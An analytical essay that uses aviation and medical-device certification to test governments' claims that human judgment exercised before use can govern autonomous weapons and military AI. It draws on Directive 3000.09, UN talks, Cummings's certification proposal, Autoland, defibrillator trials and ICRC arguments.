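# Aviation and medical device certification as a test of claims that human judgment is exercised before military AI is used

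## Certification and the claim that judgment comes before use

Certification is an authority's formal decision, made before use, that a defined product meets stated requirements for a defined use. Aviation authorities have certified aircraft since the 1920s, and the United States has examined medical devices before sale since 1976. In both fields, engineers and officials largely decide whether a machine is safe enough long before a pilot or doctor switches it on.

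Several governments say that people exercise judgment over a military system when they design, test and approve it, write doctrine for it and train its crews, as well as, or instead of, each time it is used. Governments make this life-cycle claim mostly about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It can also apply to decision-support systems, software that proposes targets, plans or assessments to people but does not itself release a weapon.

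The claim is plausible, since airline passengers trust their lives every day to judgments made in advance. But aviation and medicine show what such a judgment has to contain before anyone should rely on it, and both fields have long records of these judgments going wrong.

### How one approval covers thousands of uses

Regulators approve an aircraft's design long before an airline flies it, and the airline does not ask them for permission before each takeoff. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency grants in the EU. The certificate covers the type design, meaning the drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and software that define the aircraft. The approval holds only within operating limits, such as those on speed, weight and altitude. The manufacturer then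 has to show that each aircraft it builds matches the type design. An aircraft that matches gets its own airworthiness certificate without anyone repeating the whole test programme.

Medical devices follow a similar pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices of any real risk before they are sold, by one of three routes. In 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. In each case, the FDA's decision applies to an intended use, a written statement of what the product is for, who will use it, on whom, and under which conditions. A program cleared to flag suspected bleeding in adults' head scans is not cleared for infants' scans, even though the code would run on them.

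Aircraft and medical device approvals each cover a fixed design for a fixed use, so one approval can apply to thousands of cases that no official examines. Testers fly a few aircraft, or try a device on some hundreds of patients, and draw conclusions from that sample about all later flights and patients. Those conclusions apply only if the later product is the same as the tested one and its use resembles the tested use. Otherwise, the test results may still be true, but they no longer support a conclusion about the later case.

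Most of the requirements attached to a certificate exist to keep those two conditions true, because without them the certificate would describe the product only as it was when tested. Operating limits keep the use steady, and change control keeps the product steady through rules about which changes need new evidence or new approval. Incident feedback catches cases where the inference was wrong from the start. It combines a duty to report failures in use with the power to order corrections or withdraw approval.

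Prior approval does not usually replace judgment at the moment of use. The captain of a certified aircraft still has the authority to refuse to take off, and a radiologist can overrule approved software. Certification leaves them fewer things to judge. The captain can attend to the weather without having to assess whether the wing will hold at cruising speed, and the radiologist can attend to the patient.

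One exception that matters for weapons is the implanted defibrillator, which reads the rhythm of a patient's heart and delivers a shock without a human decision at that moment. The cardiologist who chose the patient and set the device is not present, and the approval, the prescription and the settings together replace a decision on the spot. There is therefore a respectable civil precedent for the strong form of the life-cycle claim, in which earlier judgment is exercised instead of judgment at the time of use. Whether that precedent applies to a weapon depends on what the weapon has to recognise and how anyone would know that it does.

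### The claim in the governments' own words

The claim appears mainly in texts from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has met under the treaty to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many states came to those talks asking for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Some military powers disliked the phrase because it seemed to make control depend entirely on the person who fires the weapon.

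The United States set out its alternative in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons from August 2018. American officials argued that the real issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In their view, testing, training, doctrine and clear interfaces all serve that end, but manual control of the weapon may not. They also held that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation.

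British officials submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints* to the same session. They traced a weapon from national policy and research through testing, training and command to the assessment of damage afterwards, and marked the points at which people shape what it does. In their view, control comes from all these stages together and should not rest on any one of them. Australia followed in 2019 with *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which presents control as a set of layers, including law, design, testing, training and targeting procedures.

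In November 2019 the treaty's member states adopted eleven guiding principles that reused part of this language. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and states should consider that responsibility across the weapon's life cycle. Interaction between people and machines may take various forms and occur at various stages, as long as it ensures compliance with international law. The principles are not binding. They also lack most of what makes a certificate valuable, because they set no failure rate or standard of evidence and give no outside body the power to reject a weapon.

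The claim that judgment comes before use can mean two things. The weaker version is that judgment before use adds to judgment at use, because well-designed controls and good training make it more likely that the person who fires knows what they are doing. Hardly anyone disputes this. The stronger version is that judgment before use can replace judgment at use. Suppose a weapon destroys a lorry and someone asks who judged that the lorry was a military target. "The operator did" answers the question, and "the commander did, an hour earlier" may answer it. "We tested the classifier" answers it only if the tests covered similar lorries in similar places and someone with authority looked at the error rate and accepted it. The state papers move between the two versions without much warning, so readers first need to work out which one a statement makes.

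### Directive 3000.09 in outline

The most developed text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which sets its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the first version (Department of Defense, 2012), and the department amended it in May 2017. A full reissue, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that reissue as the most recent update in March 2026. A presidential order of June 2026 to update the directive leaves the status of the 2023 text uncertain.

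The central rule of the 2023 text is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, design must allow for judgment but is not itself a form of judgment, which is closer to the modest claim than to the ambitious one. However, the glossary has no entry for human judgment or its appropriate level, though it defines terms as narrow as "state transition matrix". The definitions therefore would not prevent a department from relying on very little judgment at the moment of use.

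Around this rule, the directive sets up a process that looks much like certification. Weapons must pass verification, which checks that a product meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements suit its use. They must also pass realistic developmental and operational tests. An operational test is a military trial in which representative users operate the system in realistic conditions before full fielding. The services must establish training and doctrine for each system.

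An autonomous weapon system needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

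A fair number of systems never reach that panel. The directive exempts three kinds of weapons from the senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected; operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel; and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons for use against materiel. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, that excludes a decision-support system that only recommends targets, however closely its users follow the recommendations.

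Civil certification is also more visible to outsiders. The FAA publishes a data sheet for each type certificate, and the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the directive or to which weapons. Secrecy about weapons is unsurprising, but it means that an outsider who hears that a system "went through the 3000.09 process" often cannot find out what the reviewers approved, or whether the system was exempt from senior review.

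### Cummings and "meaningful human certification"

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and then a professor at Duke University, took the certification idea further than any of the governments had. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposed requiring "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control".

Cummings's complaint about control is partly that nobody agrees on what it means. It might mean that a person starts the launch, possibly from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches the weapon until impact and can call it off. She thought the second arrangement was worse than it sounds because it gives people a job they do badly. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it, and soldiers and pilots under time pressure tend to skip relevant information. She considered such rushed decisions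 very far from meaningful control.

The argument relies on two incidents. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks into the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s did not know they were there. One official investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Human control was about as direct as it can be, since the pilots identified the target from the cockpit and fired the missiles themselves.

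The other case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The US Air Force meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the error. A satellite-guided bomb hit the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was stationary, and planners typically have days or weeks to prepare such missions.

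Cummings used these cases to divide target identification into two layers. At the strategic layer, a decision-maker, usually a senior one, certifies that a particular target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, certification concerns whether the weapon can find and engage that target with better than human odds. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already passed at the design layer for fixed, well-mapped targets. It can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike to within metres, and it navigates without machine learning by comparing the ground with stored digital scenes. For targets that move or appear suddenly, she set a much stricter test, requiring the weapon to prove itself "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" both at identifying the target and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. She argued that if a weapon ever passed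 this test, commanders would have an obligation to use it.

She wanted the burden of proof to fall on manufacturers and on the armed services that buy from them, under international standards that did not yet exist. She also wanted to end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

In 2019 Cummings judged that no weapon relying on machine-learned vision met her test or would meet it soon. She illustrated the point with a deep-learning system's labels for a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in odd poses, such as a bus lying on its side. Her judgment reflected the technology of the time, and image recognition has improved greatly since, but her proposal does not depend on that judgment. Her argument about evidence has held up better. She wrote that engineers did not know how to predict before deployment when such a system would misidentify something.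 A higher average score does not by itself solve that problem, because a regulator also wants to know which cases the system still gets wrong.

The incidents support Cummings's argument less well than she suggests. The Belgrade bombing was a failure of the strategic layer, which she is most inclined to trust. The bomb went where the Air Force sent it, so even perfect certification of the weapon's design would not have prevented the mistake. Cummings grants that people make mistakes at this layer, but replies that the line of accountability is at least clear. Accountability after the fact has some value, but it does not make a target list correct, and the list needs evidence of its own. In the Black Hawk case, a better system for recognising helicopters might have saved 26 lives. But the radar aircraft already had the information needed to identify the helicopters, and that information never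 reached the shooter. An autonomous fighter relying on the same broken link would not have received it either. Whoever certifies such a weapon therefore also has to certify the communications and procedures around it.

How far Cummings's proposal supports the ambitious life-cycle claim depends on how its design and strategic layers differ. Only the design layer resembles a type certificate, an approval made once for many uses. The strategic layer requires a new human decision about each target. For a warehouse or a bridge, the scheme therefore keeps a person fairly close to every strike, although the decision comes earlier in the day. But when the commander can only describe the target, for example as any missile launcher inside a certain valley before nightfall, the commander certifies a description and the weapon determines what fits it. The scheme then depends almost entirely on the design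 layer, where Cummings thought the proof was missing.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Both the American and international policies are changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". This omission does not remove the phrase from the directive, but it means the president did not instruct the officials updating the directive to keep it. The memorandum does call for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and it gave defence and intelligence officials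 120 days to submit standard methods for them.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. It is not clear from the public record whether the department met the deadline or what it changed if it did. Reporting from the summer describes the order and the dispute over it, but no finished text. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that anyone can discuss with confidence. Anyone assessing a real claim should check the Department of War's public list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, for a newer edition before relying on any clause of the 2023 version.

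Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to the defense secretary on 12 June that the compressed timetable raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. DefenseScoop reported that he was worried about friendly fire as well as civilian harm, and that he asked how the new text would guard against errors in targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive had gone from a relatively obscure document to the centre of a Washington argument about using AI to drop bombs.

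Some of that argument is about what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring much of what now counts as decision support inside the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the existing definitions and keep their structure. The definition's scope matters for a life-cycle claim because the reviewers whose judgment the claim invokes never examine systems outside it.

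Congress may intervene. In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to update its directive, and a Senate panel approved a fuller set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. Final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

An aircraft generally has to meet the rules in force when its maker applied for the certificate, so the certificate's meaning depends partly on the application date. Likewise, if the Pentagon revises its directive every year, "approved under Directive 3000.09" will mean little without the approval date and the edition that applied.

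The international talks have also made limited progress. The expert group's mandate was to draw up elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty. Its working draft, which diplomats call the rolling text, has a December 2025 version and no legal force. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended on the 21st. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

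Accounts of what the states promised differ slightly. Reuters reported that they would hold further discussions to develop new rules within two years, and the headline of The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the target. The conference's Swiss chair went further in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), saying that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Since the treaty works by consensus, any one of them can block the result. For at least the next two years, then, there will be no international authority that could certify a weapon or refuse to, and a government that makes a life-cycle claim will be reporting on its own procedures.

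### What to ask of a life-cycle claim

Such a report can still be good. An outsider can test it with the questions a certifying authority would ask a manufacturer.

1. **Which decision did somebody make in advance?** "The weapon can tell a tank from a bus" and "this attack is worth the risk to the people nearby" are different judgments, and testing can support the one without touching the other.
2. **Within which limits does it hold?** The answer should name targets, terrain, weather, duration and enemy countermeasures, and what happens when the system leaves those bounds.
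3. **What failure rate did the approvers accept?** Somebody should have written down a number, or at least a comparison with human performance, before the results came in.
4. **What evidence showed that the system met it?** This includes who ran the tests, on what cases, and how closely those cases resembled the intended use.
5. **Who approved it, and could they have said no?** An approver who answers for the delivery schedule has a reason to say yes.
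6. **What happens when the system changes?** New software, new training data, a new theatre of war or a new kind of target may each break the link between the tests and the use.
7. **What happens after an incident?** Someone must have a duty to report it, and someone else the power to restrict the system or take it out of service.

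## Deciding which judgments approval can settle in advance

The question of which decision somebody made in advance has to come first, because the other six questions above are about that decision. For most aircraft and medical devices, the authority decided only that the tool was fit for a kind of job and left decisions about each particular job to the user, as with the captain and the radiologist.

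American law clearly separates the judgments that approval settles from those left to the pilot or doctor. Under federal aviation regulation 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The statute that gives the FDA its power over devices also forbids the agency to interfere when a doctor uses a lawfully sold device to treat a patient for a condition other than the one it is marketed for.

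A defence ministry that points to design and testing can therefore use ordinary certification to support only the claim that competent people judged the tool. To claim more, it has to compare its weapon with the small number of civil machines that act alone. A few diagnostic programs, including one that tests for diabetic eye disease, give a result without a doctor reading the image, but they do not treat anyone. Automatic landing systems and implanted defibrillators are better comparisons because both take physical action.

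### Automatic landing

Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s. The crew choose to use the system, on a runway with the right radio equipment. They watch it throughout and still decide whether to land or climb away.

Garmin's Autoland, made for smaller aircraft, goes further. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for some time or the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, flies there, radios warnings, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. According to King Air Magazine, it won the 2020 Collier Trophy, an American aviation prize, as the first certified system that can land an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention.

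Autoland's first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, according to Garmin, as reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), in the trade publication Aviation International News, gives the fullest account. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed the plane there safely.

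Neither pilot had passed out. The chief executive of the aircraft's operator said that the pilots used their emergency authority under regulation 91.3 to leave the system on. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and they could not use part of the system without the rest. They watched it and were ready to take over. This is an employer's account of its own crew, so it calls for some caution. If it is right, the pilots chose to allow the first emergency landing by a machine built to replace the pilot.

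Meanwhile an automatic voice was announcing "pilot incapacitation" to the tower. The designers had written that message in advance for the emergency they expected, and this time it was false. The mistake did no harm because the controllers would have cleared the runway for an aircraft in trouble anyway. But a weapon relies on the same kind of advance inference when its designers decide that a certain signature means an enemy, and a mistake there may kill people.

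Regulators could approve Autoland because the emergency it serves requires so little judgment. If nobody on board can fly, the choice is between a landing by machine and a crash, and hardly any circumstance on the day could make the crash the better option. The tower controller also made the surroundings simpler by keeping other aircraft away, telling one pilot to hold because the airport was closed.

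### The implanted defibrillator

The implanted defibrillator, the exception already mentioned, is the closest civil parallel to an autonomous weapon. It measures the heartbeat through a wire in the heart. The doctor programs two main settings. The detection rate is the number of beats per minute above which the device treats a rhythm as possibly dangerous, and the delay is how long the rhythm must last before the device acts. The device can respond with a burst of rapid pacing, which often restores a normal rhythm painlessly, or with a painful high-energy shock.

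If the rate is too high or the delay too long, the patient may faint or die before treatment comes. If the rate is too low or the delay too short, the device treats rhythms that pose no immediate danger, such as a fast beat that starts in the heart's upper chambers. Doctors long set devices to treat quickly and accepted more inappropriate shocks because they believed that only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*.

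In MADIT II, an earlier trial, upper-chamber rhythms caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks, and *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that patients who received such shocks had twice the usual risk of death. Patients with sicker hearts may also receive more shocks, so that comparison could not prove the settings were at fault.

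A randomised trial could test them. MADIT-RIT assigned 1,500 patients to one of three sets of settings. The patients had no history of the dangerous rhythms and were receiving the devices as a precaution. The results below come from the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500 patients) | Delayed (486 patients) |
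|---|---|---|---|
| At 170–199 beats per minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| At 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| At 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Had inappropriate therapy of any kind | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had an inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
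| Had appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The trial's two new settings cut inappropriate therapy by at least three-quarters, and patients fainted no more often. Nearly all of the drop was in pacing, and the differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be due to chance. About 34 patients died in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and about 21 in the delayed group. The reduction in the delayed group narrowly missed statistical significance. These are small numbers, and the ACC called the results "hypothesis generating", but cardiologists have still largely acted on them. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* recommends either of the trial's new settings, or those of a similar trial, and *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator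 therapy* puts inappropriate shocks under modern programming at 7% over four years.

People can fix criteria in advance for a machine that acts on a human body, test those criteria, and improve them. This supports the life-cycle claim, but it is also a warning, because experts had chosen the conventional settings after careful thought, and those settings stayed in use for years before anyone ran the comparison that showed they were poor. Many patients still had devices programmed before the trials.

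The figures for appropriate therapy, meaning treatment for a rhythm that really was of the dangerous type, matter most for weapons. With the conventional settings, 22% of patients received it, compared with 9% and 6% in the other two groups, who came to no more harm. Many of the rhythms would apparently have stopped by themselves, and in those cases the device identified its target correctly but treatment was unnecessary. A trial that measured only identification would have counted all of these treatments as successes.

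Heart rate is an imperfect guide to whether a patient is in danger, and *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* suggests asking the patient to confirm through a mobile phone app. A patient who can answer probably does not need a shock yet. Implantable defibrillators are about the most favourable case for deciding in advance, but some researchers would still like a person's answer to inform the decision to shock.

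The parallel with weapons has other limits. Defibrillators store the heart's signal around each episode, so specialists can determine later whether the therapy was appropriate, whereas an army may never find out who was in a lorry it attacked. The patient has also consented, and the device never has to pick the patient out of a crowd or deal with attempts to deceive its sensor. Most importantly, the risks of acting and of waiting fall on the same person, so doctors could settle the trade-off by counting how many patients fared badly under each setting. An attack sets one side's military gain against the lives of people on the other side who get nothing from it, and no trial can determine how many deaths that gain would justify.

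### Recognising a target and deciding to attack it

Part of a decision to use force does resemble counting heartbeats. A military radar transmits on certain frequencies and in certain patterns, so engineers can record those signals, mix in similar ones, and measure how often a weapon's seeker picks the wrong one. The Israeli Harpy NG is one such weapon. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) cites a description of it as circling for up to nine hours over an area people have designated and attacking enemy radars there. An approval authority could reasonably certify such a seeker against a list of radar types.

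Certifying an attack involves more than certifying a seeker. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and a good seeker helps them do this. But the rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive.

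Both halves of the proportionality comparison change from day to day, because the expected harm depends on who is near the radar and the advantage depends on the state of the campaign. A radar that covers the route of tonight's air raid is well worth destroying, but destroying it is worth much less if commanders cancel the raid. No amount of testing on a range can measure the harm or the advantage.

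The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, holds that people must make these assessments and cannot delegate them to machines. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC explains that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of each strike. The user must therefore assess every strike that could happen across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. In the ICRC's view, this is possible only under strict constraints, which keep the number of possible outcomes small.

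The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit the area and duration of their use and the number of strikes, and would require a supervisor who can intervene. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed would be off limits, because it stops being a target when they return it and a sensor can't distinguish it from a truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would completely ban autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. This ban would cover the closest military counterpart of the defibrillator, a machine that applies force to a human body by preset criteria.

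This does not require a human decision at the instant of every strike. The ICRC dates an attack from the moment a person activates the weapon, and expects the legal assessment to take place by then. That judgment is also made in advance, but only by minutes or hours, and by someone who knows the terrain, the enemy and the purpose of the mission. A test team that finished its work three years earlier knew none of those things. Because "in advance" describes both kinds of judgment, a government can switch between them without saying anything false. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military professional site, argues more bluntly that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use.

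The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) contains both ideas. Under this draft, states should ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular of the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. They should also ensure human judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle. The draft does not specify when the human assessment must happen, so a government might argue that its lawyers made it when they reviewed the design. That reading is strained because the draft has a separate provision for legal reviews of new weapons, and because it calls for judgement appropriate to the context, which a reviewer who does not know the context cannot supply.

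The draft is still not binding, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at November's review conference Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. States do seem to agree on some points about existing law. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) found that states broadly agreed that people may use autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out these legal judgments, and widely agreed that such reliance has limits. One reason participants in SIPRI's workshop gave was that some rules require context-based decisions that nobody can translate into technical indicators.

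### When there is little left to decide

The best military case for settling the whole decision beforehand is defence against incoming missiles. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, two gun systems that protect ships as a last resort. Their basic design dates from the 1970s and uses no AI. Once a person has switched one on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything that fits a preset profile, such as an object whose angle of approach and speed fall within limits the operators have set. People supervise the gun in real time and can disable it.

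A fresh legal assessment would probably add little in the few seconds before an anti-ship missile arrives. The missile is military by nature, the advantage of stopping it is the survival of the ship's crew, and over open sea there may be no civilians to harm. If the expected civilian harm is close to zero, there is no need to weigh it against that advantage. The law on precautions also requires only what is feasible, and hardly anything is feasible in that time.

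The missile defence example is a weaker reply to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) than its supporters may think, because it fits the ICRC's proposed rule. The ICRC acknowledges that armed forces have used such systems for years, and its proposed limits are roughly the conditions under which they already operate at sea. In both arguments, advance judgment is acceptable because the circumstances leave little to judge.

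The people who approve such a gun make a conditional judgment that if the sky and sea around the ship contain only threats, the gun should fire at anything with a given speed and angle. Somebody on board has to judge whether that condition holds today when deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic. The condition can fail. Schraagen notes that these systems also destroy friendly targets that match the criteria, and Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The US Army uses a land version of the Phalanx against rockets and mortar shells. If such a gun guards a base inside a city, it fires over people's homes, so the expected civilian harm is no longer close to zero, although the hardware and its test results may be much the same.

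It also matters who is responsible for the lack of time. A ship's crew has only seconds to respond because the enemy fired a missile, whereas an army that buys a fast weapon that searches for targets, for offensive use, has chosen the speed itself. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot use its choice of weapon to excuse a missing precaution if another available weapon would have left time to warn civilians or for a person to intervene. This seems right, and it means the missile-defence argument does not extend to every system whose makers advertise machine speed.

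Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, rejects the basis of the Red Cross position. He argues that the treaty article on precautions requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that autonomous systems might one day do it as well as people or better. He adds that states disagree too widely to say that the law already requires human judgment in selecting targets.

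Jensen may be right about the treaty, and it would be unwise at the moment to assume that machines will never manage the analysis. But his argument does not help a government making a life-cycle claim, which holds that people exercised the judgment earlier. Jensen argues that people need not exercise it at all, provided the machine performs the analysis properly. Anyone relying on him therefore has to show that it does, and would need a set of cases with agreed answers on when civilian harm is excessive. Cardiologists can usually agree about a stored heart rhythm, but military lawyers have no comparable way to mark a proportionality assessment right or wrong. Until they do, a certifier cannot state an error rate for such assessments.

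Critics of the Red Cross position have a fair point, though, that people also make mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, though he thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean. His story is awkward evidence for keeping people in charge of that decision, because a well-informed person on the spot got it wrong, and he grants that software comparing the sensor reports might have helped. It does support the narrower point that having a person at the scene doesn't guarantee a good decision,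 so a government that keeps one there still has to show that the person has the time and information to make it.

### Taking one weapon apart

Suppose an air force wants to use a Harpy-type radar-hunting weapon and says that human judgment went into its design. The approvers could have settled whether the seeker can tell an enemy air-defence radar from a civilian weather radar, provided the tests included weather radars. They could also have settled what the weapon does when it finds nothing, for instance by requiring it to dive into the sea or disarm itself.

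The commander who launches the weapon assesses the military advantage. If several of these weapons attack the radars of one air-defence network ahead of a raid, the ICRC accepts that the commander may weigh each strike in light of the whole attack. The commander can do that well enough at launch, much as in Cummings's strategic layer, even though the decision covers a class of targets rather than a specific target. The assessment stays sound as long as the raid is still going ahead.

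The risk to people near the radar is the hardest thing to settle in advance. Many military radars travel on trucks, and in the fifth hour of the search one of them may park beside a block of flats. Its signal is the same there as in an empty field, so a seeker that detects only radar signals cannot tell the two places apart, however thoroughly it has been certified. Either someone has to watch the area and be able to stop the weapon, or the commander has to choose a place and a length of time in which a radar could not plausibly end up near civilians. Half an hour over a desert ridge that a drone has just filmed might qualify. If the weapon searches over a town for nine hours and cannot be recalled, nobody has judged the later strikes.

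## Setting the intended use and the operating limits

The half hour and the desert ridge in that example are operating limits, and a commander could choose them well or badly. Anyone who relies on such a limit needs to know where it came from and what makes people keep to it. In civil aviation, both are usually known, as they are for an airliner's maximum operating speed.

### How an airliner gets its top speed

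Engineers start from a design dive speed, which is faster than the aircraft should ever fly with passengers. The structure has to withstand this speed, with a further margin against flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can break a wing or tail within seconds. Test pilots dive the aircraft to the design dive speed, or to a slightly lower speed that becomes the proven maximum.

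Federal rules for large aircraft determine how far below dive speed airline crews have to stay. In the main calculation, the aircraft is cruising steadily when something pushes its nose down. It follows a path 7.5 degrees steeper for 20 seconds, and then the pilot pulls out at one and a half times normal gravity. The speed it gains is the minimum gap between design cruising speed and dive speed, unless gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes require a larger one. The maximum operating speed may not exceed the design cruising speed. Test pilots then simulate likely upsets, including passengers moving about the cabin, and must regain control after the speed warning without exceptional strength or skill.

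The Airbus A320's maximum operating speed is 350 knots, or 82% of the speed of sound at high altitude. This limit goes into the limitations section of the flight manual, which the authority approves, with a statement that crews may not deliberately exceed it. A red-and-black strip marks the limit on the cockpit's speed display, and a warning must sound once the aircraft is more than 6 knots over. Federal aviation regulation 91.9 requires anyone operating an aircraft to comply with the limits in its manual, markings and placards. A captain may exceed the speed limit if an emergency requires it, but the flight data recorder records the speed, and the FAA can suspend the certificate of a pilot who exceeded the limit without good reason.

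Some numbers in a flight manual can be mistaken for limits. Many manuals give a "maximum demonstrated crosswind", which is the strongest side wind in which test pilots happened to land. Unless the manual lists it as a limitation, a crew may legally land in a stronger crosswind, though many airlines forbid it. Similarly, a general who reports that a weapon "has worked in winds of 30 knots" may mean that it must not fly in stronger winds, or only that nobody has tried it in them.

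Aircraft designers can build a limit into the software or rely on the crew to observe it. If an A320 goes too fast, its flight software raises the nose, and in normal operation the pilots cannot override it. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can still exceed the limit. On most airliners, only the crew's calculations prevent an overloaded takeoff.

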